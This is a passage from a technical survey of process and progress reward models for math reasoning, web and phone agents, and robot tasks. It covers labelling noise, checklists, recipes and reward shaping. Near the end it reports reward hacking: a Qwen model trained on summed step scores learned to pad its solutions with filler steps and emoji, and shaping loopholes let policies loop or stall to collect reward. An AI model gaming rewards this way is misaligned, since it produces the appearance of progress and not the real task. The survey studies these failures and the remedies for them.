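| Ratio of at least 0.8 | 75.2 |
| Ratio of at least 1.0 | 72.3 |

The label made a difference of at most three points. Having the model reason about each step, and run code to check it, before giving a verdict made a much larger difference. A version trained on the same data without this reasoning scored 60.0. The researchers had discarded about half of their data, keeping only solutions on which the ratio labels matched another language model's verdicts on correctness. This filter probably removed many of the steps on which progress and correctness differ.

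With a cutoff of 0.8, the label also no longer distinguishes steps that make progress from steps that don't. The restatement and the slip both pass. Five consecutive steps that each keep 85% of the success rate would all pass, even though together they would cut the rate from 0.50 to 0.22.

### How much noise the labels contain

A stricter cutoff does worse partly because a success rate from a few completions is uncertain. In the example, the useful step raises the rate from 4/16 to 8/16. If the completions are independent, the standard error of this change is

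√(0.25 × 0.75/16 + 0.5 × 0.5/16) ≈ 0.17

The gain of 0.25 is only about 1.5 standard errors, so a step that did nothing could fairly easily produce a gain that large by chance. The slip's change of −0.06 is about a third of a standard error. For a change of that size to be twice its standard error, the developer would need about 500 completions before the step and 500 after it.

An error in one count also affects two steps, because the same count serves as "after" for one step and "before" for the next. If the true success rate after the substitution were 0.40 and the 8 successes were luck, the substitution would look too good and the restatement would probably look harmful.

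GenPRM uses 32 to 128 completions per step, with more for harder problems. Suppose a restatement leaves the true success rate at 0.50, and the completer makes 64 attempts before it and 64 after. Noise alone would put the ratio below 1.0 about 46% of the time, but below 0.8 only about 10% of the time. The lenient cutoff therefore rejects fewer harmless steps but accepts some harmful ones.

Ratios are especially unstable when successes are rare. Going from 1 success to 2 doubles the ratio, and after zero successes the ratio is undefined. *Enhancing Bug-Exposing Test Generation via Step-Level Credit Assignment and Self-Distillation* (2026), which applies relative progress to writing software tests, requires a success rate of at least 0.5 after zero successes. Its researchers checked 450 labels by hand and corrected 46.

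Hard labels avoid the subtraction, but more completions can make them less accurate. If a completer reaches the right answer 5% of the time after a wrong step, the step gets a positive label 19% of the time with 4 completions and 96% of the time with 64. Shao and colleagues compared automatic labels with their own judgments of 160 steps from grade-school problems. Hard labels were 86% accurate with 4 completions and less accurate with more, while soft labels kept getting closer to the human ones.

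More completions per step also leave less computation for labelling other solutions. Setlur and colleagues found it better to cover more solutions when the budget was small and to reduce the noise in each label when it was large.

### Right answers from wrong steps

Sampling more completions does not correct a label that measures the wrong thing. If the completer repairs a mistake, or reaches the right answer by making a second one, the faulty step looks correct.

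ProcessBench includes 259 solutions to olympiad-level problems from the Omni-MATH collection that reach the right answer but contain an error along the way. A Qwen model trained on Math-Shepherd's data located the error in 1.2% of them, while the same base model trained on PRM800K located it in 28.2%.

Monte Carlo labeling can also err in the opposite direction, marking a correct step as wrong when the completer is too weak to finish from it. In the Qwen comparison, the model trained on Monte Carlo labels classified 91.2% of entirely correct solutions to grade-school problems as correct. On Omni-MATH it did so for only 54.4%, compared with 95.4% for the model trained on the judge's labels. The Monte Carlo model had apparently learned to treat difficult steps as wrong.

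Shao and colleagues found that larger completers gave better labels, and that labels got markedly worse when the team removed the test questions from the completer's training data. Part of the labels' apparent accuracy may therefore come from the completer having trained on those questions.

Zhang and colleagues dealt with both kinds of error by keeping only solutions for which the completions and the judge agreed on where the first error was. About 40% of the 860,000 solutions remained, and a model trained on them did about as well on ProcessBench as one trained on all the judge's labels. A model trained on a larger filtered collection scored 73.5 and located 56.0% of the errors in the Omni-MATH solutions with right answers. But the filter adds a check on correctness, so we can learn little from the result about how well success rates measure progress.

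### An exact label for a puzzle

In some puzzles, a program can work out whether a solution is still possible. *On Reasoning Correctness Directions* (Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues, October 2026) introduces one such task, ChainSearch, based on the Countdown numbers game. A player combines six numbers by arithmetic to make a target, using each number at most once. A state is reachable if some sequence of legal moves still leads from it to the target. A BACK move returns the player to an earlier state.

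A smaller invented puzzle has the numbers 2, 3 and 10 and the target 23. Adding 2 and 3 leaves 5 and 10, which cannot make 23, so the label changes from reachable to unreachable. BACK restores the original numbers, and the label returns to reachable. Multiplying 2 by 10 keeps the target reachable, and adding 3 finishes the puzzle. Unlike a first-error label, this label can recover after a mistake is undone, and it doesn't depend on any completer's skill or luck.

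The label is exact only if the search is complete. Nwadike and colleagues illustrate a dead end with an example that can be solved. The numbers are 3, 6, 10, 10, 50 and 75, and the target is 425. They write that after 6 × 75 = 450, the player cannot reach the target without going back, but 50/10 = 5, 10 × 3 = 30, 30 − 5 = 25, and 450 − 25 = 425. The mistake may be confined to the written example, but it shows how easily someone judging by eye can mistake a solvable state for a dead end.

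Reachability also measures whether success is still possible, not how close it is. In the same puzzle, the quickest solution is 10 × 50 − 75. Adding 3 to the other 10 uses up a move and brings the target no closer, but the label stays "reachable". The minimum number of operations remaining would measure progress better. It starts at two, stays at two after the addition, and drops to one after 10 × 50. Like the count of steps left in a Lean proof, it measures effort, but wasted moves don't reduce it.

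Nwadike and colleagues used the labels to study a model with 3 million parameters, not to train a reward model. Linear probes could predict from the model's hidden states whether the current state was reachable, but pushing the hidden states in the corresponding direction did not reliably help. In the tests on attention heads, the best runs on 256 problems corrected five wrong answers but made three or four right ones wrong.

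Nobody has a practical way to compute reachability for ordinary mathematics. It would also be nearly useless there, because a writer can always cross out a mistake and start again, so the solution is reachable from every state. A useful label has to measure how likely a particular solver is to reach it, and estimating that again requires a completer.

### Exploration that pays off late

Reachability does not measure what the model learns from a dead end. After BACK, the numbers are the same as before the failed attempt, but the model has ruled out one route. A success rate can reflect this because the completer's input includes the failed attempt.

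Suppose four approaches look equally promising, one works, and the completer can try only one. The completer's chance of success is 1/4 at first and 1/3 once the model has ruled out a wrong approach. This gain of 0.08 is real, but it is only half a standard error when each rate is estimated from 16 completions. Before the model abandons the wrong approach, the completer's success rate may fall, since a completer often continues the approach already written.

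Labelling methods that look for the first failing step can miss a later recovery. *An Efficient and Precise Training Data Construction Framework for Process-supervised Reward Model* (2025) describes one such method, OmegaPRM, which finds the step by binary search. It tests the middle of a solution, then the middle of whichever half should contain the failure. This takes about four tests for a 16-step solution, but it works only if solutions never recover after failing.

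GenPRM makes a similar assumption. Once no completion succeeds, it sets the success rate of all later steps to zero. If the completer has a 1% chance of solving a problem, there is a 28% chance that all 128 completions fail, and a later breakthrough would then receive no credit.

Setlur and colleagues argue that step rewards should not simply measure correctness, because models may need to explore by writing trivial, repetitive or even incorrect steps before they reach an answer. Their method rewards a step that raises the prover's success rate, even if the solution later fails. But a long exploration still looks idle or harmful until it raises that rate.

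### Does position return through the success rate?

Success rates might rise through a solution simply because fewer steps remain in which to make a mistake. A model could then predict them partly from the step number, as it can with an elapsed-time label.

If the same model writes and completes the solutions, the average label does not rise. Gains and losses balance, as they do for the tokens that a model's steps save. For example, a model that solves 40% of problems has an average label of 0.40 at the start. At the end, 40% of its solutions have a label of 1 and the rest have 0, so the average is still 0.40.

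The balance disappears if a team keeps only successful solutions, because the average label must then rise from its starting level to 1. It also disappears when one model writes the solutions and another completes them. The average label then starts at the completing model's success rate, c, and ends at the share of written solutions that are right, g, so it changes by g − c. If the writing model solves 40% of problems and the completing model solves 60%, the average label falls by 0.20, and it rises by the same amount if the models are swapped.

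First-error labels fall on average as the step number rises. If each step has a 5% chance of introducing an error, 95% of solutions are still correct after one step but only 60% after ten. A clock baseline that sees only the step number could exploit any of these trends, so researchers should report how well it predicts their labels, separately for right and wrong solutions.

The available evidence is less direct. In ChainSearch, a probe predicted whether the final answer would be right better than chance early in the trace, and its predictions mostly improved as the trace went on. By the end, it scored a right trace above a wrong one about 94% of the time. The outcome becomes more certain later in the trace, so late labels cluster near 0 and 1, even if their average stays the same. Zhang and colleagues found a related pattern in four open process reward models, which gave their lowest score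 to the final step in more than 40% of solutions. Their scores apparently depended more on the answer than on the steps before it.

Judges that are not given a success rate can also have a position bias. *LUCID* (2026) compared the verdicts of GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, with the true share of correct steps at each stage of a solution. The model severely underrated later steps, especially restatements in the last fifth of a solution, which it accepted 43.9 percentage points less often than it should have. A build-up of real errors cannot explain this gap, because the verdicts were compared with the true share at the same stage.

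## How is progress labelled for web and phone agents, and where do the labels fail?

A web or phone agent is a language model that operates a browser or an app by clicking, typing and scrolling. Its actions are as easy to log as the lines of a written solution, but like a robot, it changes something outside itself, and much of that change is invisible. *WebOperator* (Dihan, Hashem and colleagues, 2025) divides a website's state into a temporary part, such as open menus and the scroll position, and a persistent part, such as the site's database and the browser's cookies. The agent sees the page but not the server, so it may see the same page whether or not an order went through.

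Single actions also differ more in importance than a robot's movements do. The back button undoes most clicks, but one click can place an order or delete an account. An agent answering a question about an article must read it, even though reading changes neither the page nor the server.

### Recipes in place of a clock

*ProgRM* (2025) describes a progress reward model for phone agents. The paper rejects t/T as a label because it does not suit failed episodes and gives full credit to "hollow" steps, the paper's term for exploration and repetition that do not advance the task.

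Their alternative looks for the actions that successful episodes have in common:

1. For each task, a program sorts the successful episodes into groups. It measures the similarity of two episodes by their longest common subsequence, which is the longest list of actions that occur in both in the same order, possibly with other actions in between. Dividing its length by the length of the shorter episode gives the similarity, and the threshold for sharing a group is 0.6.
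2. The longest common subsequence of each group becomes a "recipe". A task can have several.
3. For each episode that needs labels, the program picks the recipe that the episode completes most fully.
4. An action that matches position κ in a recipe of L actions gets the label κ/L. Any other action keeps the label of the last matched action before it.

Two taps match only if they are identical. Two typed entries match in proportion to how similar their meanings are, and two waits count as 0.4 of a match, because some waiting is necessary.

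Suppose an agent has to find an article on pruning roses and bookmark it. The recipe is to tap the search box, type the topic, open the article and tap the bookmark button. The agent takes ten actions, of which the first, fourth, fifth and tenth match the recipe.

| Action | What the agent does | t/T | Recipe label | Recipe credit per action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Taps the search box | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
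| 2–3 | Scrolls down and back up | 0.2–0.3 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 4 | Types the topic | 0.4 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 5 | Opens the article | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 6–9 | Scrolls through the article | 0.6–0.9 | 0.75 | 0 |
| 10 | Taps the bookmark button | 1.0 | 1.00 | 0.25 |

With t/T, every action gets 0.1, so the six actions that made no progress get 60% of the credit, whereas the recipe gives them none. If the agent had tapped "share" at the end instead of the bookmark button, t/T would still have finished at 1. The recipe label would have stayed at 0.75, and the three useful actions would have kept their credit. An outcome label would have marked the whole episode as a failure.

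The recipe label can stall but never fall, because matches must follow the recipe's order. If the agent leaves the article after action 5, the label stays at 0.75. As with time labels for robots, a trained model can still learn to lower its estimate after a setback by averaging over many episodes. In one published episode, the model's estimate dropped when the agent went back after a search, then recovered.

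The model receives the agent's complete list of earlier actions along with the current screen, so it could estimate progress by counting actions. To get more successful training episodes, the researchers took existing ones and inserted or removed actions with no effect, such as scrolling down and up again, which makes the number of actions a weaker guide to the progress label. They did not report how well the action count alone predicts progress, which would have shown whether the model could rely on it.

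### How much the recipes help

The researchers tested their models on tasks in the WikiHow app, with 427 tasks for training and 150 for testing. This benchmark gives a reward when the agent reaches certain milestones, so they could train one progress model on labels from the milestones and another on labels from recipes, and compare both with an outcome reward model. They then used rewards from each model to train the same agent, which had 7 billion parameters and completed 56.0% of the test tasks after imitation alone.

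| Source of rewards | Tasks completed | Correct verdicts on success | Average error in estimated progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress model, milestone labels | 62.0% | 94.0% | 0.036 |
| Progress model, recipe labels | 59.3% | 90.7% | 0.126 |
| Outcome model | 58.7% | 73.3% | 0.171 |

The completion rates correspond to 93 tasks with milestone labels, 89 with recipe labels and 88 with the outcome model. The one-task difference between recipe labels and the outcome model is no evidence of an advantage, and even the five-task lead of milestone labels could easily be chance. Training 50% longer with milestone labels raised completion to 67.3%, but there is no equally long run of the other models for comparison.

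The differences in the verdicts are much larger. The outcome model passed 33 failed episodes as successes, while the recipe model passed 11 and the milestone model 2. However, each model seems to have judged episodes from the agent trained on its own rewards, because the share of episodes that really succeeded in each test equals that agent's completion rate. An agent trained on a lenient model's rewards may produce more of the failures that the model accepts. The last column of the table also favours the milestone model, because the researchers defined true progress by evenly spaced milestones.

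The progress rewards reduced failures from repeated useless actions more than imitation or outcome rewards did, as one would expect if hollow steps no longer earn credit. But *ProgRM* does not include a model trained on t/T in its main experiments or its appendix. The case for using recipes rather than elapsed time rests on the argument about hollow steps, and nobody has measured how much of the benefit a time label would also have provided.

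Forty of the test tasks required the agent to find an article and answer a question from it. None of the trained agents got more than 15% of these right, while the original model got 17.5% before any training on the app. The researchers think imitation training weakened the model's general language ability. A recipe also would not help much on these tasks, because it can record that an agent opened the article and gave an answer, but not whether the agent read the relevant passage. If one successful agent had to scroll to the passage and another found it at the top of the page, the scroll is left out of the recipe and counts as hollow.

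### Checklists

A checklist describes what the agent should achieve and leaves open which buttons it presses. Kim, Chae and colleagues (2025), in *Web-Shepherd*, trained a model that reads the user's instruction and writes a list of subgoals, usually three to five. For each action the agent proposes, the model writes a short assessment and marks every subgoal "Yes", "No" or "In Progress". The score is the average over the list of

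P(Yes) + 0.5 × P(In Progress)

where P is the probability the model assigns to each mark. If the model is certain that two of four subgoals are complete, one is under way and one is untouched, the score is (1 + 1 + 0.5 + 0)/4 = 0.625.

Kim and colleagues tested the scores by having an agent propose five actions at every step and take the one with the highest score. The agent was GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, and the test was WebArena-lite, a set of 165 tasks on working copies of websites such as a shop and a forum.

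| Model that scored the actions | Used a checklist | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None (the agent acted alone) | – | 23.64% |
| GPT-4o-mini | no | 15.75% |
| GPT-4o-mini | yes | 24.24% |
| Web-Shepherd | yes | 34.55% |

Without a checklist, the untrained scorer made the agent perform worse. Adding a checklist prevented this, but most of the gain came from training the scorer. When the agent was the larger GPT-4o, using GPT-4o-mini with a checklist as the scorer lowered the success rate from 31.52% to 26.67%, while using Web-Shepherd raised it to 39.39%.

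A model that only tracked elapsed time could not have produced these gains, since all five proposed actions come at the same step and would get the same score. In a sample of 30 successful and 30 failed episodes, the scores rose steadily through the successes and stayed almost flat through the failures, whereas elapsed time increases in both.

Dihan and colleagues reused this scoring method in a more elaborate search, with GPT-4o writing the checklists, scoring the actions and running the agent. The system completed 54.6% of the 812 tasks in the full WebArena benchmark. Much of this result probably comes from the search. In a comparison on 155 tasks using the same checklist scorer, basic tree search completed 51.6%, and the full system, which has better rules for choosing actions and returning to earlier pages, completed 60.0%. The search also adds up the scores of duplicate proposals, so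 an action's final score partly reflects how often the agent proposed it. For example, an action proposed twice at 0.4 outranks one proposed once at 0.5.

### Estimating the chance of success

A third kind of label needs no list of steps. Xi and colleagues train their model to predict the chance of success after each action, which they call promise, and the change in that chance from one action to the next, which they call progress. One set of predictions gives both values, because the training loss penalizes errors in the change as well as in the chance itself.

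For example, suppose an action raises the true chance of success from 0.4 to 0.6. One model predicts 0.5 before and after, and another predicts 0.5 and then 0.7. Every prediction is off by 0.1, so the two models do equally well on promise. But only the second model predicts the increase of 0.2 correctly, so its additional penalty is lower.

Xi and colleagues tested this on WebShop, a simulated online store with more than a million products. A 3-billion-parameter agent searched by keeping the eight best partial attempts and trying eight actions from each. It succeeded on 76.0% of tasks with their scores, compared with 54.5% with a value model that gives every step the final result of its episode. The two methods differ in both the training target and the source of the labels. When the researchers used Monte Carlo labels, success was 70.5%, so how the labels are made also matters. For a 0.5-billion-parameter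 agent, the lead over the value model was only five points, 62.5% to 57.5%.

*Watch Every Step! LLM Agent Learning via Iterative Step-Level Process Refinement* (Xiong, Song et al., 2024) uses Monte Carlo labels to find an agent's mistakes. At each step of an expert's episode, the agent chooses its own action. A fixed copy of the agent then finishes the task five times from the expert's action and five times from the agent's. If the agent's action leads to a lower average result, and its episode also ends worse than the expert's, the pair becomes a training example of what to do and what to avoid. On WebShop, a Llama-2 agent trained this way earned an average reward of 71.3 out of 100, compared with 60.2 for imitation alone and 67.4 for a method that compares only whole episodes.

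With only five continuations per action, the difference between two success rates near one half has a standard error of 0.32. The researchers required a difference of more than 0.5 for household tasks that end in either success or failure, but only 0.01 for WebShop. WebShop's partial marks vary less than success-or-failure results, but a gap of 0.01 could still easily be due to chance. Requiring the episode to end worse as well removes some of the actions wrongly labelled as mistakes.

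### Judging actions in the light of later ones

As with logging in before posting a comment, the purpose of an action may become clear only several steps later. Shang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive-Group Process Rewards for GUI Agents*, therefore wait until an episode ends. A language model divides it into groups of consecutive actions with a common subgoal, using the intentions that the agent wrote down as it worked. It then judges from the screenshots whether each action took effect and whether it was useful, exploratory, redundant or harmful. It also judges each group's contribution to the whole task. The reward for an action is

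action score × (0.1 + 0.9 × group score)

An agent that formats a chart perfectly in the wrong spreadsheet might have an action score of 1 and a group score of 0, which gives a reward of 0.1.

In October 2026 this method judged 81.2% of actions correctly on CUARewardBench, a collection of clearly good and clearly bad actions on desktop computers. The same model, a 27-billion-parameter Qwen, scored 67.3% with a standard prompt from the benchmark, and the larger GPT-5 scored 77.7%. Putting the whole episode in one group reduced the method's accuracy to 75.4%, and using fixed windows of five screenshots reduced it to 73.4%. Accuracy evidently depends on the length of the stretch judged together, and a fixed number of steps is a poor way to choose that length.

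Accuracy was much lower on CUAStepBench, which labels every step of an episode, including the ambiguous ones. The method found 57.0% of the mistakes, and 69.1% of its alarms were false. This gives an F1 score of 40.1 out of 100, still the best in the comparison.

Shang and colleagues also used the rewards to train an agent on desktop tasks from the OSWorld benchmark. Over three evaluations, it completed 34.5% of 140 tasks on average, compared with 30.4% for an agent trained only on outcomes. The standard deviations were 5.7 and 5.1 points, so the 4.1-point gain may not be real.

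A simpler approach is to compare actions with each other instead of scoring them on an absolute scale. *From Trajectories to Grounded Preferences* (2026) trains models to pick the best of several actions in a given state, because absolute scores are hard to compare across differently designed websites. Its models improved success in a search on WebArena-lite by 14.21% with GPT-4o as the agent and 12.83% with GPT-4o-mini. Like the choice among five actions above, this comparison doesn't use elapsed time. It also doesn't show whether the chosen action is useful, which a user or supervisor might want to know, since one action ranks first even when all of them are useless.

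### Valid routes that the label does not recognize

The agent looking for advice on roses might find the article on the app's front page and open it. If the only recipe begins with a search, the agent's first matching step may be tapping the bookmark button. The label then stays at 0 until the last action, when it jumps to 1. The final label is correct, but the tap that opened the article gets no credit. A new recipe can fix this once enough agents have succeeded by the same route, so unusual routes are labelled worst.

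In *Adaptive Milestone Reward for GUI Agents* (Zheng, Mo and colleagues, 2026), a language model summarizes a successful episode as a list of milestones and rewrites the list during training when the agent finds a better way to do the task. On AndroidWorld, a benchmark of phone tasks, an agent trained this way succeeded 44.0% of the time, compared with 41.4% for one trained with fixed milestones written by people. On a second benchmark, the fixed milestones did better, with 63.0% against 61.1%. Updating the list therefore made little difference overall, though having a model write it saves people that work.

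The milestones also have a strict order. Suppose the list puts setting a calendar event's date before setting its time, but the agent sets the time first. The agent gets no reward for this, because the program is still checking for the date. Once the agent sets the date, the program checks for the time, which the agent has no reason to set again. Every later milestone then goes unrewarded too.

Kim and colleagues avoid much of this by writing coarse subgoals. Their checklists combine two filters on a shopping site into a single item called "filtering", so the agent can set them in either order. But the scorer may tick the item after the agent has set only one filter.

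### Checklists with the wrong items

Checklists can also include subgoals that the website does not support, such as using a filter on a site without filters. Kim and colleagues found this to be one of the three most common errors. If one item out of four is impossible, a perfect episode can score no more than 0.75. This does no harm when the model compares actions at the same step, since every action loses the same 0.25, but it matters if a developer uses the score to decide whether the task is finished, or if the agent keeps looking for the filter.

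An item missing from the checklist is harder to notice, as with the robot assembly procedure that left out tightening the screws. If the user asks for a refundable ticket and no subgoal mentions refunds, the score can reach 1 for a non-refundable one. Better checklists made Web-Shepherd's scores more accurate, but it still made errors even with the reference checklists. It misread some pages, and it sometimes gave a low score to a scroll that would have revealed the needed information one step later.

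### Actions without their effects

Recipes and milestones describe actions, so an action can earn credit even if it achieves nothing. Under the formula in *ProgRM*, a match at the last position of a recipe gets the label 1 whether or not the earlier positions matched. Suppose the agent searches for roses, opens an article about planting them, and bookmarks it. If the bookmark button is the same on every page, the final tap matches position four of four, and the failed episode ends with a label of 1. This may explain some of the failures that the recipe model labelled as successes.

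The trained model also made an error that the labels do not explain. Some agents gave an article a thumbs-down when the task called for a thumbs-up, and both the recipe model and the outcome model sometimes scored the result highly. The two ratings use different buttons, so the wrong tap should not have matched the recipe. The model had apparently learned that rating an article completes such tasks, but not that the rating has to be the one the task called for.

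Zheng and colleagues' method has a similar weakness. Its program compares a description of the agent's action with a milestone such as "Search button clicked" and gives credit if the two texts are similar enough, without checking whether any results appeared.

Search methods that score an action before the agent takes it cannot check the action's effect. Dihan and colleagues reduce the problem by rejecting actions that are bound to fail, such as clicking a disabled button or opening an address that does not exist. On their 155 tasks, this check raised the success rate of a simple agent without search from 49.0% to 53.6%.

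Even after an action, the evidence may be missing from the model's input. Many web agents read the accessibility tree, a text description of a page made for screen readers and similar software. The tree omits pop-up alerts, even though an alert may be the only sign that a form was invalid. Dihan and colleagues add the alerts to the tree. Shang and colleagues check a screenshot taken after each action, which catches visible errors but not an order that the server later rejects.

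### Equal shares for unequal subgoals

Benchmarks often report partial progress as well as success. *AgentBoard* (2024) introduced a "progress rate" for language-model agents across nine environments to detect improvements too small to change the success rate. In *Talk, Evaluate, Diagnose* (2026), a language model checks an agent's conversation with a user against a list of subgoals, and progress is the proportion achieved. Measures based on recipes, milestones and checklists also give each item equal weight.

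To book a flight, for example, an agent has to search, choose a flight, enter the passenger's details and pay. After the third subgoal the score is 0.75, but the user has no ticket, and the fare may be gone in ten minutes. Weighting each stage by its average duration, as one of the robot methods does, would make the score more misleading, because payment may take a single click and would then receive almost no weight.

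Giving each subgoal equal credit may do little harm to comparisons of agents over many tasks, as long as the benchmark reports full completion separately. It matters more in training, because an agent gets as much credit for typing a name as for completing the purchase. A separate problem, according to Xiong and colleagues, is that subgoal feedback from benchmarks is often too sparse to guide individual steps.

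An estimate of the chance of success needs no weights. If most attempts fail at the payment page, the estimate stays low until the agent gets past that page, but it is already high beforehand if payment almost always works. This is a good reason to prefer such estimates, but producing them requires many attempts.

### Attempts that nobody can take back

Monte Carlo labels require returning to the same point in a task many times, which Xiong and colleagues could do because they worked in simulators. A ten-step episode with five continuations per step needs about 50 additional runs, and on a real shopping site each successful run would place an order. Even for a simulated phone, *ProgRM* describes such sampling as too slow and resource-intensive, because many simulators cannot quickly restore an earlier state. This is one of the paper's reasons for developing recipes.

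Replaying earlier actions does not reliably return an agent to an earlier state, because pages change between visits and an action that alters the server's data can invalidate every state the agent saw before it. WebOperator first tries the replay in a separate browser tab and gives up if the page no longer matches its record. Before each action, it guesses whether the effect will be permanent, treating most buttons as risky. After the action, it checks whether the browser sent the kind of request that usually changes data on a server. This check comes too late to prevent harm, but it found that only about 37% of the actions marked as risky were permanent.

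Xi and colleagues label steps without running continuations from the middle of an episode. They combine the final result of each complete attempt with the model's estimates at later steps, and on WebShop this took about half as many tokens as Monte Carlo labelling. They still collected 16 complete attempts for each task. In a simulated store these attempts use only computation, but on a live site the agent could buy the same product up to 16 times.

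## What does a policy learn when it is rewarded on a progress score?

Training makes a policy do more of whatever earns reward, so it can learn bad habits from errors in a progress score. Whether it does depends partly on how developers turn the scores into rewards.

In the invented episode A, the robot folds the shirt in 8 steps, while in episode B it slips, stalls and needs 16. Suppose a perfect progress estimator scores the shirt every two steps. If the reward is the score itself, the total is 0.25 + 0.5 + 0.75 + 1 = 2.5 for A and 3.75 for B, so the worse episode earns more because it lasts longer. If the reward is the change in the score, the robot in B loses 0.25 when it slips and gains 0.25 when it recovers the lost ground, so both episodes total 1.

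Written reasoning has the same problem. If step scores are added up, ten steps that score 0.9 each earn 9 and a solution padded to twenty such steps earns 18, so the policy will learn to pad even if every score is correct.

### When extra rewards leave the best policy unchanged

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which extra rewards are safe to add to a task's own reward. They start with a potential, Φ, which assigns a number to every state. When the policy moves from state s to state s′, it earns an extra

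F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor, the amount by which a reward shrinks for each step of delay. Over an episode of T steps, the intermediate terms cancel and leave

γ^T Φ(s_T) − Φ(s_0)

If the potential is zero at the end of the episode, only −Φ(s_0) remains, and the policy cannot change its starting state. From any later state s, the extra rewards likewise lower the value of every action by Φ(s), so the ranking of the actions stays the same. A policy is therefore optimal with the extra rewards exactly when it is optimal without them. Ng and colleagues also proved that any other kind of bonus can make a worse policy optimal unless one assumes more about the task.

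Lecture slides by Klassen (2016) illustrate the theorem with a bicycle that receives −1 for every move and 100 at its goal. Adding a bonus of 3 for each move toward the goal makes a forward move worth +2, while a move back is still worth −1. Going forward and back then earns 1 per loop, so with no discounting the bicycle does best to loop forever. If moving back also subtracts 3, each loop loses 2, as it did without the bonus. Klassen quotes a similar result from a 1998 experiment, in which a simulated bicycle learned to circle its starting point.

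The proof doesn't require the potential to be accurate. Even a progress score that is higher for a crumpled shirt than for a folded one would leave the best policy unchanged. *Progress Reward Model for Reinforcement Learning via Large Language Models* (2026) relies on this property. A language model writes the progress function, and the policy receives the change in progress plus a reward for success.

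A poor score can still slow learning down. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that adding these rewards has the same effect as using the potential as the learner's initial guess at the value of each state. The ideal guess is the true value under the best policy. With a bad guess, the learner explores dead ends first, and a training run with a fixed number of attempts may end before it moves on from them.

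### Conditions that are easy to break

The end of the episode causes the most trouble because a natural progress score is nonzero there, at 1 after a success and perhaps 0.8 after a near miss. Suppose a robot earns 1 for a finished fold and can choose between two methods. A bold fold succeeds half the time and otherwise leaves the shirt at 0.1. A cautious fold succeeds 40% of the time and otherwise leaves it at 0.8. On success alone, the bold fold is better, 0.5 to 0.4. If the robot also earns its change in progress, the averages become 1.05 and 1.28, and the cautious fold wins. For episodes of limited length, *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) gives the remedy of setting the potential, here the progress score, to zero in every end state. The last step then subtracts all the partial credit earned earlier.

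Some developers deliberately keep the partial credit. *Tev* (2026) keeps it because agents attempting very hard tasks may otherwise have no successes to learn from, and *Long-Horizon Language Model Reinforcement Learning via Progressive Point Matching* (2026) keeps it for failed attempts. *ProCredit* (2026) also adds the total change in progress to the outcome reward. In *Tev* and *ProCredit*, any success still outscores any failure. The same is true of the two folds, but the cautious one has the higher average score. *ProCredit*'s guarantee that the best policies stay the same applies to solvable tasks, and neither fold succeeds every time.

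The discount used in the progress reward also has to match the learner's. If a learner with γ = 0.99 is rewarded with the plain change in score, it can gain 0.2 by lifting a sleeve and lose 0.2 by dropping it one step later. Discounting reduces the loss to 0.198, so each cycle nets a reward of 0.002.

The potential must also be a number attached to the state, though according to *Agentic In-Context Learning* (2026), the state can include the history and the turn number. TimeRewarder, which Liu and colleagues link to potential-based rewards, comes close to this form but does not guarantee it, because its model predicts the offset between each pair of frames directly. If the model predicts +0.02 for a reach and −0.01 for the withdrawal, the robot earns 0.01 each time it reaches and withdraws. Training on pairs in both orders reduces such gaps but does not rule them out.

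### A clock inside the score

Suppose a robot is folding a shirt, and a model scores its progress as the average of the true progress and the fraction of a 100-step time limit that has passed. If the robot's reward at each step is the change in this score, it gets 0.005 per step from elapsed time, whatever it does. The episode ends when the shirt is folded or the time runs out.

| What the robot does | Total change in score | Total with a bonus of 1 for success |
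|---|---|---|
| Finishes at step 40 | 0.70 | 1.70 |
| Waits and finishes at step 100 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| Leaves the shirt three-quarters folded until the limit | 0.875 | 0.875 |

Without a bonus, the robot earns more reward by leaving the shirt unfinished than by folding it quickly. The bonus makes finishing the better choice, but the robot still earns the most by waiting until the last moment. A penalty above 0.005 per step would remove the reason to wait. Setting the potential to zero at the end would too, because the robot would then lose all the reward it had earned from elapsed time.

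If the reward at each step is the score itself, the robot has a much larger incentive to wait. Holding a shirt at a score of 0.9 for 60 steps yields a total reward of 54, and finishing it would stop the reward. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) warns that such repeated bonuses can favour longer episodes and delayed endings. A bonus given only once per milestone cannot accumulate in this way, though it can still change which episodes the policy learns to produce.

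If a time limit is part of the task, an attempt that runs out of time has ended, and its potential should be zero. If the limit is only a convenience for collecting data, the state keeps its potential, and the learner should count the reward it would expect from continuing.

### Padding in language models

In *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024) trained a small Qwen model on mathematics with a reward for right answers plus the summed scores of a process reward model. The Qwen model learned to pad its solutions with many short steps that contributed nothing, and eventually with steps consisting of one word or an emoji. The process reward model gave these steps low scores, such as 0.20 for the emoji and 0.13 for a step reading "nothing". But any positive score adds to the total, and one padded solution received 146.42, compared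 with 5 for a right answer.

Gao and colleagues tried two remedies. Clipping subtracts a threshold from every score and replaces positive results with zero. With a threshold of 0.9, a step that scores 0.95 gets a reward of 0 and one that scores 0.6 gets −0.3, so extra steps can never add reward. The difference method subtracts the next step's score from the current step's score. The rewards from any step onward then add up to that step's score, plus the reward for a right answer, however many steps follow. This method rewards a drop in progress instead of an increase, so the 1999 theorem does not apply to it, but it does remove the reward for length.

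| Reward in training | Accuracy, most probable tokens | Accuracy, random sampling |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 24.9% | 16.8% |
| Right answers only | 30.6% | 27.1% |
| Right answers and summed step scores | 11.2% | 14.7% |
| Right answers and clipped scores | 30.3% | 28.4% |
| Right answers and score differences | 30.7% | 28.0% |
| Right answers and both remedies | 31.4% | 28.2% |

After the first of five passes through the data, the model trained on summed scores was already worse than before training, and its performance fell further in later passes. The remedies prevented this decline, but using the step scores then improved performance by only about a point more than rewarding right answers alone.

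Two simpler fixes did not work in tests on artificially padded solutions. A fixed penalty for each step fails when it is smaller than the padded step's score. With a penalty of 0.5, for example, a step that scores 0.9 still adds 0.4 to the total. Averaging the scores stops the total from growing, but a policy can raise the average by repeating its best step. Steps that score 0.9 and 0.5 average 0.7, and adding three more copies of the first step raises the average to 0.82. *rePIRL* (2026) nevertheless uses the average when training its reward model, to reduce such exploitation.

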